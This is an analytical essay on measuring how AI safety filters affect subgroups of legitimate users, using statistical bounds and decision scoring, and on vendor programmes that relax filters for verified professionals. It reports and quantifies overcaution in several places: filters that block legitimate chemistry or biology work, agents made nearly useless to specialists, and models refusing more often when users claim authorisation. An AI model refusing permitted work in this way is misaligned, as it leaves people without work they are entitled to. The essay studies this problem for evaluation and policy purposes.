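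### Screening for harm with a looser threshold

All these precautions make it easier to miss real harm to a small group. Guo, Wei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* that strict corrections often lack the power to confirm which group is worst affected. They studied whether statins, which lower cholesterol, raise the risk of diabetes, using records of 17,023 people divided into six groups by sex and genetic risk. The overall effect was not significant, but they found a significant effect among women at high genetic risk when they used a less conservative correction designed for the worst-affected group alone. The records did not show who took statins, so the study used a gene variant that acts on the body in a similar way. The result is therefore a good reason for caution and further study, but it does not measure the effect of the drug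 itself.

False alarms also do harm. The ISIS-2 investigators estimated that giving streptokinase to patients it could not help might cause one or two deaths per thousand, while withholding both streptokinase and aspirin from patients they could help might cause about fifty. If a developer exempts a group from a safety rule because of a false alarm, that group loses the rule's protection.

A developer can avoid choosing between the two errors by using a loose threshold to decide which cells to retest and a strict one to decide which effects to accept as real. The table assumes that the rule lowers success by 12 points in one of the 36 cells and has no effect in the others. It uses the same noise assumptions as the earlier sample-size tables, and the tests are one-sided, for losses only.

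| Design | Total tasks | Chance of finding the harmed cell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks per cell, Bonferroni | 3,600 | 19% |
| 156 tasks per cell, Bonferroni | 5,600 | 37% |
| 100 tasks per cell at the 20% level, then 250 new tasks in each flagged cell with Bonferroni | About 5,600 | 72% |

The loose screen catches the harmed cell 90% of the time and flags about seven others by mistake. The retest then finds the real harm in 80% of the cases that reach it, and the chance of a false finding anywhere stays below 5%. Medical researchers can rarely retest this way because a second trial takes years, but a developer can often run 2,000 more agent tasks in a day. The retest must use only new tasks because the first results were used to flag the cells. If the possible harm is severe, the developer can suspend the rule in the flagged cells during the retest, provided the old rule is safe enough for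 a few more days.

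## Measuring how concentrated the harm is

A developer who knows that a rule harms some groups still needs to find out how many units it harms and how badly. Even a perfect A/B test can't fully determine this. Each unit succeeds under both rules, fails under both, gains (a failure becomes a success) or loses (a success becomes a failure). The share of units that lose is called the fraction negatively affected. The test measures the success rate under each rule, and the four shares must add up to 100%, which gives only three equations for four unknowns, however many users take part.

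Counting a click as a success, each of these fits the earlier example of a website where half of the users click under either design:

| | Succeed under both | Gain | Lose | Fail under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Half change | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Everybody changes | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

### Bounds on the fraction negatively affected

Although the data can't pin down the fraction, they do limit it. Kallus derives the tightest possible bounds for an outcome that is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). If μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) are the success rates under the old and new rule among units with features X, then:

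Lower bound = E[max(μ₀(X) − μ₁(X), 0)]

Upper bound = E[min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X))]

The lower bound is the sum of the falls in success rate, leaving out groups that improved. If a group drops from 80% to 40%, at least 40% of its units lost. For the upper bound, a unit can lose only if it succeeds under the old rule and fails under the new one, so the losers can't outnumber the old rule's successes or the new rule's failures.

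In the invented example of the sentence about hazardous materials, success fell from 80% to 79.9% overall. Without the task type, the bounds are 0.1% and 20.1%. With it, they are:

| Task type | Share of tasks | Old rule | New rule | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 80% | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chemistry | 5% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks | 100% | 80% | 79.9% | 2% | 20.1% |

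The lower bound rises from 0.1% to 2% because the gains on ordinary tasks no longer cancel the losses in chemistry. The upper bound stays the same because both groups have fewer failures under the new rule than successes under the old one. It would fall to 19.6% for all tasks if the developer also separated textbook chemistry, which the rule didn't affect, from synthesis, where success fell from 80% to zero. Both bounds for synthesis are 80%, since every task that used to succeed now fails.

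Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people. Without information about the participants, the lower bound on the share harmed by a switch from private to public counselling was zero. When the calculation included their age, education, work history and other features, the lower bound was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so the switch must have kept some people from finding a job.

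### What repeated runs add

The gap between a group's two bounds is the smallest of its success and failure rates under the two rules. A developer who runs one task many times can treat that task as its own group.

| Task | Old rule | New rule | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 38% | 40% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

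The bounds nearly meet for A and B because the agent almost always passes or almost always fails under the old rule. They meet exactly only if the outcome is certain under at least one rule. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, which is about medical treatment, Dawid and Senn (2023) call such certainty "a most unusual state of affairs". It should be more common with agents, since many tasks are either easy or hopeless for a given configuration.

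Suppose repeated runs show that, under the old rule, agents completed 80% of the tasks of each type in every run and failed the rest in every run. Suppose also that, under the new rule, they still complete every ordinary task they completed before and still fail the chemistry tasks they failed before. The fraction negatively affected is then exactly 2%, and 20.1% is no longer possible.

Harm to a single run is different from a lower success rate for a task. In Task C, the rule has no effect on the success rate, yet 16% of independent pairs of runs go from success to failure. If the two runs in each pair share their random numbers, there may be no such pairs. The share of runs that go from success to failure therefore depends on how the developer matches the randomness, and no experiment can show which matching is right. The success rate doesn't depend on the matching, so for most purposes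 it is more useful to ask which tasks the rule makes less likely to succeed, and by how much.

The lower bound counts every apparent fall in a task's success rate and ignores every apparent rise, so chance variation tends to make it too high. With 20 runs of each task under each rule and an 80% success rate, the formula would give a lower bound of about 5%, instead of zero, for a rule change that has no effect. Kallus avoids this with cross-fitting, which uses separate data to identify the tasks that lose and to measure their losses. Sorting some tasks wrongly then tends to make the estimate too low, so it is still a valid lower bound in large samples.

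### The average effect on the worst-hit share

The fraction negatively affected counts a task whose success rate falls by 1 point the same as one that falls by 80. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, therefore studies the average effect among the share α of units with the worst effects. The name for this measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

CVaR_α = max over β of { β + E[min(effect − β, 0)] / α }

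The best β is the effect at the boundary of the worst-hit share. The formula also works when that boundary falls in the middle of a group with equal effects. Using the two task types in the invented example:

| Worst-hit share of tasks | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 1% | −40 pp |
| 5% | −40 pp |
| 10% | −19 pp |
| 50% | −2.2 pp |
| 100% | −0.1 pp |

The figure for 10% is an average of chemistry tasks, which lost 40 points, and an equal number of ordinary tasks, which gained 2. A developer who publishes only that figure makes the harm look milder and more widespread than it is.

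These figures also treat all chemistry tasks as if they lost 40 points. Kallus proves that the true effect on the worst-hit units is at least as bad as the one calculated from group averages. If synthesis tasks lose 80 points and textbook questions lose nothing, the worst-hit 1% lose 80 points, not 40. To estimate how much worse the true effect could be, the developer must assume something about how much effects vary within each group. For example, if no task's effect is more than 20 points below its group's average, the worst-hit 10% lose between 19 and 39 points.

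For single runs that either succeed or fail, CVaR depends only on the fraction negatively affected (FNA) and the average effect (ATE):

CVaR_α = max{ −1, −FNA/α, 1 + (ATE − 1)/α }

Kallus's published lemma has the wrong sign on its last term. The result must equal the average effect at α = 1, as it does with the sign used here. With an FNA between 2% and 20.1%, the worst-hit 10% of runs lose between 20 and 100 points on average, which is too wide to be much use. CVaR is more informative for task success rates, which can fall by any amount.

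Kallus tested the method on the French counselling data. The switch to public counselling raised the share of people who found work within six months by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. At 90% confidence, a group containing 56% of participants had a negative average effect. Some people in that group must have gained or had the same result either way, because fewer than half of participants can lose when the average effect on a yes-or-no outcome is positive. With only four features (age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region), the method found no significant harm. A developer who records too little about tasks could miss concentrated harm in the same way.

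A developer may care about a particular size of loss, such as the 10 points at which a customer could claim a refund. Lambros and Melo (2025), in *Welfare at Risk*, reverse Kallus's bound to find the largest share of units whose average loss reaches such a threshold. In the invented example this is 17.5% of tasks, although only 5% lose anything, so it is not the share of tasks that each lose 10 points. They also show that bounds from one population can be too optimistic for another. In the example, if chemistry grew from 5% to 10% of the work, the average loss among the worst-hit 10% would rise from 19 to 40 points. Their robust version reports the worst case over all populations within a chosen statistical distance of the one in the study.

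### The share of the total loss

The worst-hit units can have large losses and still account for only a small part of the total harm. To measure concentration directly, the developer divides the total loss of the worst-hit 1% or 10% by the total loss of all units that lost.

The total loss used to calculate each share of the harm must exclude gains. In 100,000 tasks, chemistry loses 2,000 successes under the invented rule. The worst-hit 1% of tasks account for 400 of these, or 20% of the loss, and the worst-hit 10% account for all of it. Dividing by the net loss of 100 successes would give the worst-hit 1% a meaningless share of 400%.

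Each rule in this table lowers success by 2 points on average:

| Who loses | Average effect, worst 1% | Average effect, worst 10% | Share of loss, worst 1% | Share of loss, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task loses 2 pp | −2 pp | −2 pp | 1% | 10% |
| 10% of tasks lose 20 pp | −20 pp | −20 pp | 10% | 100% |
| 1% lose 80 pp, the rest 1.2 pp | −80 pp | −9 pp | 40% | 46% |

The last rule's harm is the most concentrated when measured by the share of the loss that falls on the worst-hit 1%, but the rule above it is the most concentrated when measured by the worst-hit 10%. Publishing both shares keeps researchers from picking the cut-off that looks better. The total loss should be published with them, because a large share of a tiny loss is still tiny.

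The winner's curse can make harm look concentrated when it isn't, because tasks that do worse by chance are more likely to rank among the worst hit. If the rule change has no effect and each task is run 20 times under each rule with an 80% success rate, the worst-hit 10% of tasks will appear to lose 22 percentage points on average and account for 44% of all losses. Ranking the tasks on one set of runs and measuring their losses on another removes this bias, but some tasks will be misranked, so the harm will then tend to look somewhat less concentrated than it is.

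Harm concentrated in a few tasks may or may not be concentrated in a few people. If 5% of customers do only chemistry, those customers lose 40 points, but if chemistry is 5% of every customer's work, each customer loses 0.1 points. The launch filters on Fable 5 were closer to the first case, because they flagged few sessions overall but nearly all of some specialists' work. The developer should therefore calculate the shares for users and organisations as well as for tasks.

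### Why comparing percentiles does not show who lost

A common alternative compares the outcome distributions under the two rules, percentile by percentile. Suppose three users' agents take this long to finish a job:

| User | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 28 min |
| B | 20 min | 9 min |
| C | 30 min | 19 min |

The fastest time falls from 10 to 9 minutes, the middle one from 20 to 19, and the slowest from 30 to 28. Every percentile improves, but user A's wait rises from 10 minutes to 28. Comparing percentiles would show who lost only if everyone kept the same place in the order. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is almost useless because nearly every percentile is the same under both rules.

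Kallus quotes the economists Imbens and Wooldridge, who prefer percentile comparisons because policymakers should choose between whole distributions of outcomes. He replies that this suits someone choosing between lotteries, but that fairness depends on what happens to each person. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different questions. Percentiles show whether slow jobs are still common under the new rule, but not whether the same users have them.

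The two distributions contain some information about who gained. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) uses them to bound the average effect among units that would have done badly without the treatment. In data on microfinance, the average effect was not significant, but the effect on the poor was significantly positive for several definitions of poor. A developer could use such bounds to check whether a rule hurts users whose agents already perform badly, though a paired experiment makes the bounds unnecessary.

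### Tighter bounds and separate causal paths

The upper bound of 20.1% assumes that outcomes under the two rules conflict as much as the data allow. In practice, easy tasks tend to succeed under both rules and hard ones tend to fail under both. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use this to narrow the bounds. If ρ is the correlation between a unit's two outcomes within a group, the share of the group that loses is:

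μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ √[μ₀(1 − μ₀) μ₁(1 − μ₁)]

In the invented example, the upper bound falls from 20.1% to 16.1% if ρ is not negative for either task type. If ρ is also no higher than 0.5, the lower bound rises from 2% to 8.4%. Most of these losses are on ordinary tasks, so many members of that group must have lost even though the group improved on average.

Wu and colleagues applied the formula to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the artery to the lungs. The procedure appeared to raise deaths within 30 days by 5.5 percentage points. The usual bounds on the share of patients it harmed were 7.4% and 29.0%. Assuming a non-negative correlation between patients' outcomes with and without the catheter lowered the upper bound to 20.7%. This assumption is plausible for patients, since healthier ones tend to do better either way. It is less plausible for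 a rule that blocks tasks an agent used to complete while helping with those it used to fail.

A developer may also want to know how a rule causes harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates harm that a treatment causes directly from harm that it causes by changing an intermediate step. The two parts don't add up to the total harm. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose a rule contains a warning and also makes agents ask a person for help. In half of the tasks, the warning alone would make a successful agent fail, but the person's help lets it succeed. In the other half, the warning alone would make a failing agent succeed, but the person's help makes it fail. No result changes, so the total harm is zero, yet each path harms half of the tasks. Keeping the request for help and dropping the warning might then work better for some tasks.

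Yan and colleagues can only put bounds on these shares, and to do so they must assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the intermediate step and the outcome. Agent developers may be able to avoid that assumption by switching the warning and the request for help on and off separately.

### Should decisions count harms that nobody can confirm?

Wu and colleagues describe two groups of patients. In one, a drug saves 80% and kills 20%. In the other, it saves 60% and makes no difference to the rest. In both groups, the drug raises survival by 60 percentage points on average. If half of the unaffected patients would survive either way, survival in both groups is 20% without the drug and 80% with it, so no trial of the drug alone could tell the groups apart. Researchers disagree about whether the difference between the groups should matter to the person who decides.

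Dawid and Senn call the approach that counts such harms "dangerously misguided". Giving each patient the treatment with the higher recovery rate for people like them produces the most recoveries, so any method that sometimes chooses differently produces fewer. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, argue that a doctor who prescribes a drug that trials have found to be as good as the alternative has met the standard of medical care, even though some patients might have done better on the alternative. "First, do no harm" therefore can't mean avoiding every such case.

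By contrast, Mueller and Pearl read the same maxim as giving more weight to harm than to benefit, according to *Quantifying Harm* (2022). Critics object with an example from Russian roulette, in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Someone who gives only half credit for lives saved by choosing the second gun may prefer the first, which is absurd. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that with the same numbers, this weighting looks reasonable in a courtroom. If cash bail prevents 14% of defendants from being rearrested but causes the rearrest of another 12%, a judge might refuse to impose it because the state would be causing that harm. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice when the preferences cover what would have happened as well as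 what did.

Choosing between options by counting winners and losers can also produce a cycle of preferences. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a case with three options for tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better result than no treatment, weak antibiotics give at least half a better result than strong ones, and no treatment gives at least two thirds a better result than weak ones. A developer who accepts every edit that helps at least as many tasks as it harms could likewise end up with a rule that is worse for most tasks than the original. Koch and colleagues accept that pairwise comparisons can produce such cycles, and describe another way of applying the same preferences that always gives a consistent order.

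The harder problem is that data often can't settle the matter. Suppose a developer counts each loss as w times as important as a gain. Since the share that gains equals the average effect plus the share that loses, the rule's net value is:

Net value = ATE − (w − 1) × FNA

If w is 1, the average effect is enough to determine the rule's net value. Otherwise the net value also depends on the FNA, which the developer can usually only bound. For the ordinary tasks in the invented example, the average effect is +2 points and the FNA is between 0% and 18%. If losses count double (w = 2), the rule's net value on those tasks is between −16 and +2 points.

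Repeated runs can make this range much smaller. A developer can also avoid most of the dispute by counting only falls in tasks' success rates, which further runs can confirm. Koch and colleagues object to a similar proposal, which averages over chance before weighing harms against benefits. They show that the averaging can be done in more than one way, and that the resulting preferences can violate a standard axiom. Their objection applies to giving such losses extra weight in a decision, not to reporting which tasks became less likely to succeed and by how much.

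## Deciding whether to keep, narrow or withdraw the rule

Once the developer has estimated a rule's effects, it has five main options: keep the rule for everyone, rewrite it to catch legitimate work less often, exempt groups whose identity the developer has verified, send flagged cases to a person or a weaker model instead of refusing them, or withdraw the rule. The choice depends on how much harm each option prevents, how much legitimate work it disrupts, and how much of that disruption may fall on one group.

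### Scoring the five options

Suppose a developer has tested a new filter for hazardous chemistry. All the numbers are invented. Without the filter, the developer's agents get 100,000 legitimate tasks a month, 5% of them in chemistry, and complete 80% of both the chemistry tasks and the others. They also carry out 100 harmful requests. The filter flags half of the legitimate chemistry tasks, 0.25% of the other legitimate tasks and 90 of the harmful requests.

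A rewritten filter would flag fewer legitimate tasks and fewer harmful requests. An exemption would lift the original filter for chemists who prove where they work. These chemists do 70% of the chemistry tasks, but impostors among them would get six harmful requests through. A fallback would send whatever the filter flags to a weaker model, which would complete 56% of the flagged legitimate tasks but also 18 of the flagged harmful requests.

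| Option | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate tasks lost | Loss to the worst-hit group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the filter | 90 | 2,190 | 40 pp (all chemists) | 2,310 |
| Rewrite it | 80 | 845 | 15 pp (all chemists) | 3,155 |
| Exempt verified chemists | 84 | 790 | 40 pp (unverified chemists) | 3,410 |
| Fall back to a weaker model | 72 | 657 | 12 pp (all chemists) | 2,943 |
| Withdraw the filter | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

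The score counts each harmful request stopped as worth 50 legitimate tasks, then subtracts the tasks lost. The figure of 50 is a judgement, but it doesn't need to be exact, because the exemption scores highest at any value between about 11 and 233. Above that range, keeping the filter scores highest.

Now suppose the developer requires every group to have a success rate of at least 60%. That rules out keeping the filter. It also rules out the exemption, because chemists who can't prove where they work would still complete only 40% of their tasks. A developer who looked at all chemists together would miss this, since their combined success rate under the exemption is 68%. The rewrite has the highest score of the remaining options, but it lets through four more harmful requests a month than the exemption and loses 55 more legitimate tasks.

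The case for a floor is that an agent that fails three in five chemistry tasks is nearly useless to a chemist, even if the total loss is small. But with a floor, poor results in one tiny group could block a rule that protects everyone else. The developer can reduce this risk by setting a minimum group size or by applying the floor to the average for the worst-hit 5% of tasks. The developer can also check which options each floor would rule out. A floor of 70% would rule out everything except withdrawing the rule, which would let through all 100 harmful requests.

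Because the estimates are uncertain, the lower end of the confidence interval should be above the floor, not just the estimate. If chemists' true success rate under the rewrite is 65%, the developer needs about 560 chemistry tasks for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual one-sided 5% level, that the rate is above a 60% floor.

Rewriting the filter and also exempting verified chemists may work better than either change alone. If impostors got the same share of requests through, the combination would stop 75 harmful requests and lose 320 legitimate tasks. Its score would be 3,430, slightly higher than the score for the exemption alone, and unverified chemists would be at 65%. The developer would have to test the combination, because the effects of two changes don't always add up.

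Human reviewers might do better still. If they approved 90% of the flagged legitimate tasks and stopped 95% of the flagged harmful requests, they would stop about 86 harmful requests and block only 219 legitimate tasks. But they would have to review about 2,800 cases a month. At ten minutes each, that is about 470 hours, or three full-time jobs. Every flagged user would also have to wait for a review.

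### Learning an exemption from the data

In this example the developer already knew which group to exempt. When there are hundreds of features, software can search for an exemption, which statisticians call policy learning. A policy π(x) is 1 if units with features x get the new rule and 0 if they are exempt. Compared with leaving everyone under the old rule, its gain is:

Gain(π) = E[π(X) × effect(X)]

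If any policy is allowed, the best one applies the rule wherever its conditional effect is positive and exempts all other cases. For example, the sentence about hazardous materials raised success by 2 points on ordinary tasks and lowered it by 40 points in chemistry. The best policy therefore exempts chemistry, which raises the average effect from −0.1 to +1.9 points.

Real effects are uncertain, so the developer works from estimates:

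1. Calculate a doubly robust score φᵢ for each session in an A/B test.
2. List the policies that are simple enough to explain, such as decision trees with two or three questions.
3. Choose the policy with the highest average of π(Xᵢ)φᵢ.
4. Measure that policy's gain on data that played no part in the first three steps.

The outcome has to include the harm the rule prevents. If it counted only completed tasks, the software would exempt everyone the rule inconveniences, including attackers. Harmful requests are rare in live traffic, so the developer will usually have to estimate the prevented harm from separate tests.

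The policy should also use only features that people can't easily change. If the exemption depends on the words "for my thesis", many people will soon add those words to their requests. The exemption should also be built into the software, because in the network-defence study by Campbell and colleagues, models refused requests more often when users said they had authorisation.

Even the best exemption may leave some tasks worse off. Kallus extends the bounds on the fraction negatively affected to cover any change of policy. Applying the hazardous-materials sentence to everything harms between 2% and 20.1% of tasks. Applying it to everything except chemistry harms between 0% and 17.1%. The exemption removes all the harm we can prove from the group averages, but the sentence may still harm some ordinary tasks. Kallus shows that we can never prove from the data that the best policy gives anyone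 the wrong treatment, and can seldom rule it out.

Fresh data matter because the winner's curse affects this search too. Suppose a rule improves the outcome by 1 point in each of 20 equal groups, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. About eight groups will appear to be harmed by chance. Exempting them will seem to raise the average outcome by 1.5 points but will lower it by 0.4, because those groups lose a rule that was helping them. Fresh data would, on average, show the 0.4-point loss.

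The fresh test can focus on the exempt groups, since everyone else gets the same rule either way. A second test after launch is also worth running, because an exemption gives attackers a reason to join an exempt group, and data from before the exemption cannot show how many will try.

### Exemption schemes in use

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen their safeguards for approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one programme for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity programme in *Trusted Access for Cyber* and its biology programme in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

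| Scheme | Who it is for | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | More precise safeguards; a specialised cyber model needs further approval |
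| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | A less restricted version of its services |

Anthropic's exemptions lift only part of the rule. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets safeguards suited to professional research, but Anthropic keeps all its other safeguards. The cybersecurity programme matters most to penetration testers and others whose work Fable 5.1 still redirects to an Opus model. The programme began with looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic would extend it to tasks such as sorting and validating vulnerabilities, and then add access to Mythos.

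OpenAI's security scheme has grown in a similar way. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added higher tiers for people who give more proof that they are defenders. OpenAI describes three levels, all based on GPT-5.5. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5, so the current levels may differ. The default level has standard safeguards. The middle level covers most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The highest level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for authorised attacks on a client's own systems, and buying a contract does not guarantee access.

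Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills, the work they plan to do and the workspace they will use. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favours large firms. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. They can't pass the access on to customers, and they should keep it in a workspace separate from any customer-facing product.

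None of these descriptions gives the number of applicants, the share approved, the time an application takes or the amount of misuse among approved users, all of which an outsider would need to fill in the exemption row of the decision table. Anthropic does publish benchmark scores for the same model with and without the looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks for agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Scores for earlier models on this benchmark had standard errors of about 4 points, so the 0.7-point gap is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that Fable's filters have little effect on general scientific computing, but they could hinder a virologist's work far more.

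### Uniform or targeted rules

A uniform rule is easier to predict and audit because everyone works under the same text and an auditor has only one version to test on each agent configuration. Adding five exemptions that can overlap produces 32 combinations, and agents could behave differently under each one.

Uniform rules are also harder to game, because there is no exempt group for impostors to join. Anthropic says that distillation often involves thousands of fake accounts. If an identity check wrongly accepts 5% of fake identities and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 20 fake identities has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that its checks will not prevent all misuse, but it expects them to reduce the risk considerably when combined with its other safeguards.

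A targeted rule depends on the developer's ability to check who belongs to the target group. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals, but it cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, as ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reported. Another objection to targeting is the power it gives developers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

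The argument for targeted rules is that a uniform rule can make an agent almost useless to a few professions, as Fable's launch filters did for biologists. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Loosening the rule for everyone would help these researchers, but also attackers. No filter can distinguish a researcher from an attacker if their requests are identical, but an identity check adds information the requests don't contain.

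The check also turns away some of the people it is meant to help. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom are attackers, and the check passes 90% of legitimate applicants and 5% of attackers. It stops nine or ten attackers and refuses 999 legitimate applicants. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher reported passing the identity check but still being refused. The researcher said that customer support had no way to escalate the case, and that Anthropic's programme had accepted them immediately. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a refusal can be a poor guide to whether an applicant is legitimate.

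The schemes' rules also exclude some people. A biologist can't join OpenAI's life sciences programme if their institution has no service agreement with the company. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. Approved users may also lose some privacy, because Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

Exemptions can also be slow to arrive. Twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme and expected to open it to other scientists soon. The rewritten biology filter had reached every user more than three weeks earlier, without anyone having to apply.

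It therefore seems best to rewrite a rule for everyone first, and to reserve exemptions for legitimate work that still looks the same as misuse. A strict check is justified if a single impostor could cause a catastrophe, even if it wrongly refuses many people. If an impostor could do only limited damage, a light check followed by monitoring is probably better. Either way, people who fail the check need a way to appeal and a weaker model to use in the meantime. The developer should also report on refused applicants separately, because good results for the scheme's members will otherwise make the harm to everyone else harder to see.

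### A one-page reporting standard

Outsiders can judge a rule change only if the developer publishes enough detail, which usually fits on one page. The right-hand column below is an invented entry for the rewritten chemistry filter.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact rule text | Full wording and threshold of the old and new versions |
| Population and weights | 100,000 legitimate tasks a month, 5% in chemistry; each counts once, and one harmful request counts as 50 |
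| Effects by pre-named group, with 95% intervals | Chemistry: loss of 15 pp (11 to 19). Ordinary tasks: loss of 0.1 pp (gain of 0.7 to loss of 0.9) |
| Worst-hit groups found by search | Chemical synthesis: loss of 26 pp at first and 18 pp (12 to 24) in 400 new tasks, so confirmed. Translation: loss of 9 pp at first and 1 pp (gain of 5 to loss of 7) in 400 new tasks, so not confirmed |
| Concentration | Chemistry has 5% of the tasks and 89% of the losses; the rule harms between 0.8% and 20.8% of tasks |
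| Untested groups | Languages other than English; runs of more than 200 steps; customers' own scaffolds |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at the next change to the model, scaffold or filter, whichever comes first |

Publishing the exact text of a filter rule could help attackers find gaps in it. The developer may then have to show the full text to an outside auditor and publish only a summary. A summary is less informative, because two rules with the same summary can have quite different effects.

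The list of untested groups is the easiest part to leave out. Without it, readers may assume the rule change didn't harm a group that the developer never tested.

Estimates need an expiry date because models and filters change quickly. An estimate made when Fable 5 launched would have been out of date within a month. When an estimate expires, the developer can start by rerunning the tests for the worst-hit groups, which takes far fewer tasks than repeating the whole experiment.
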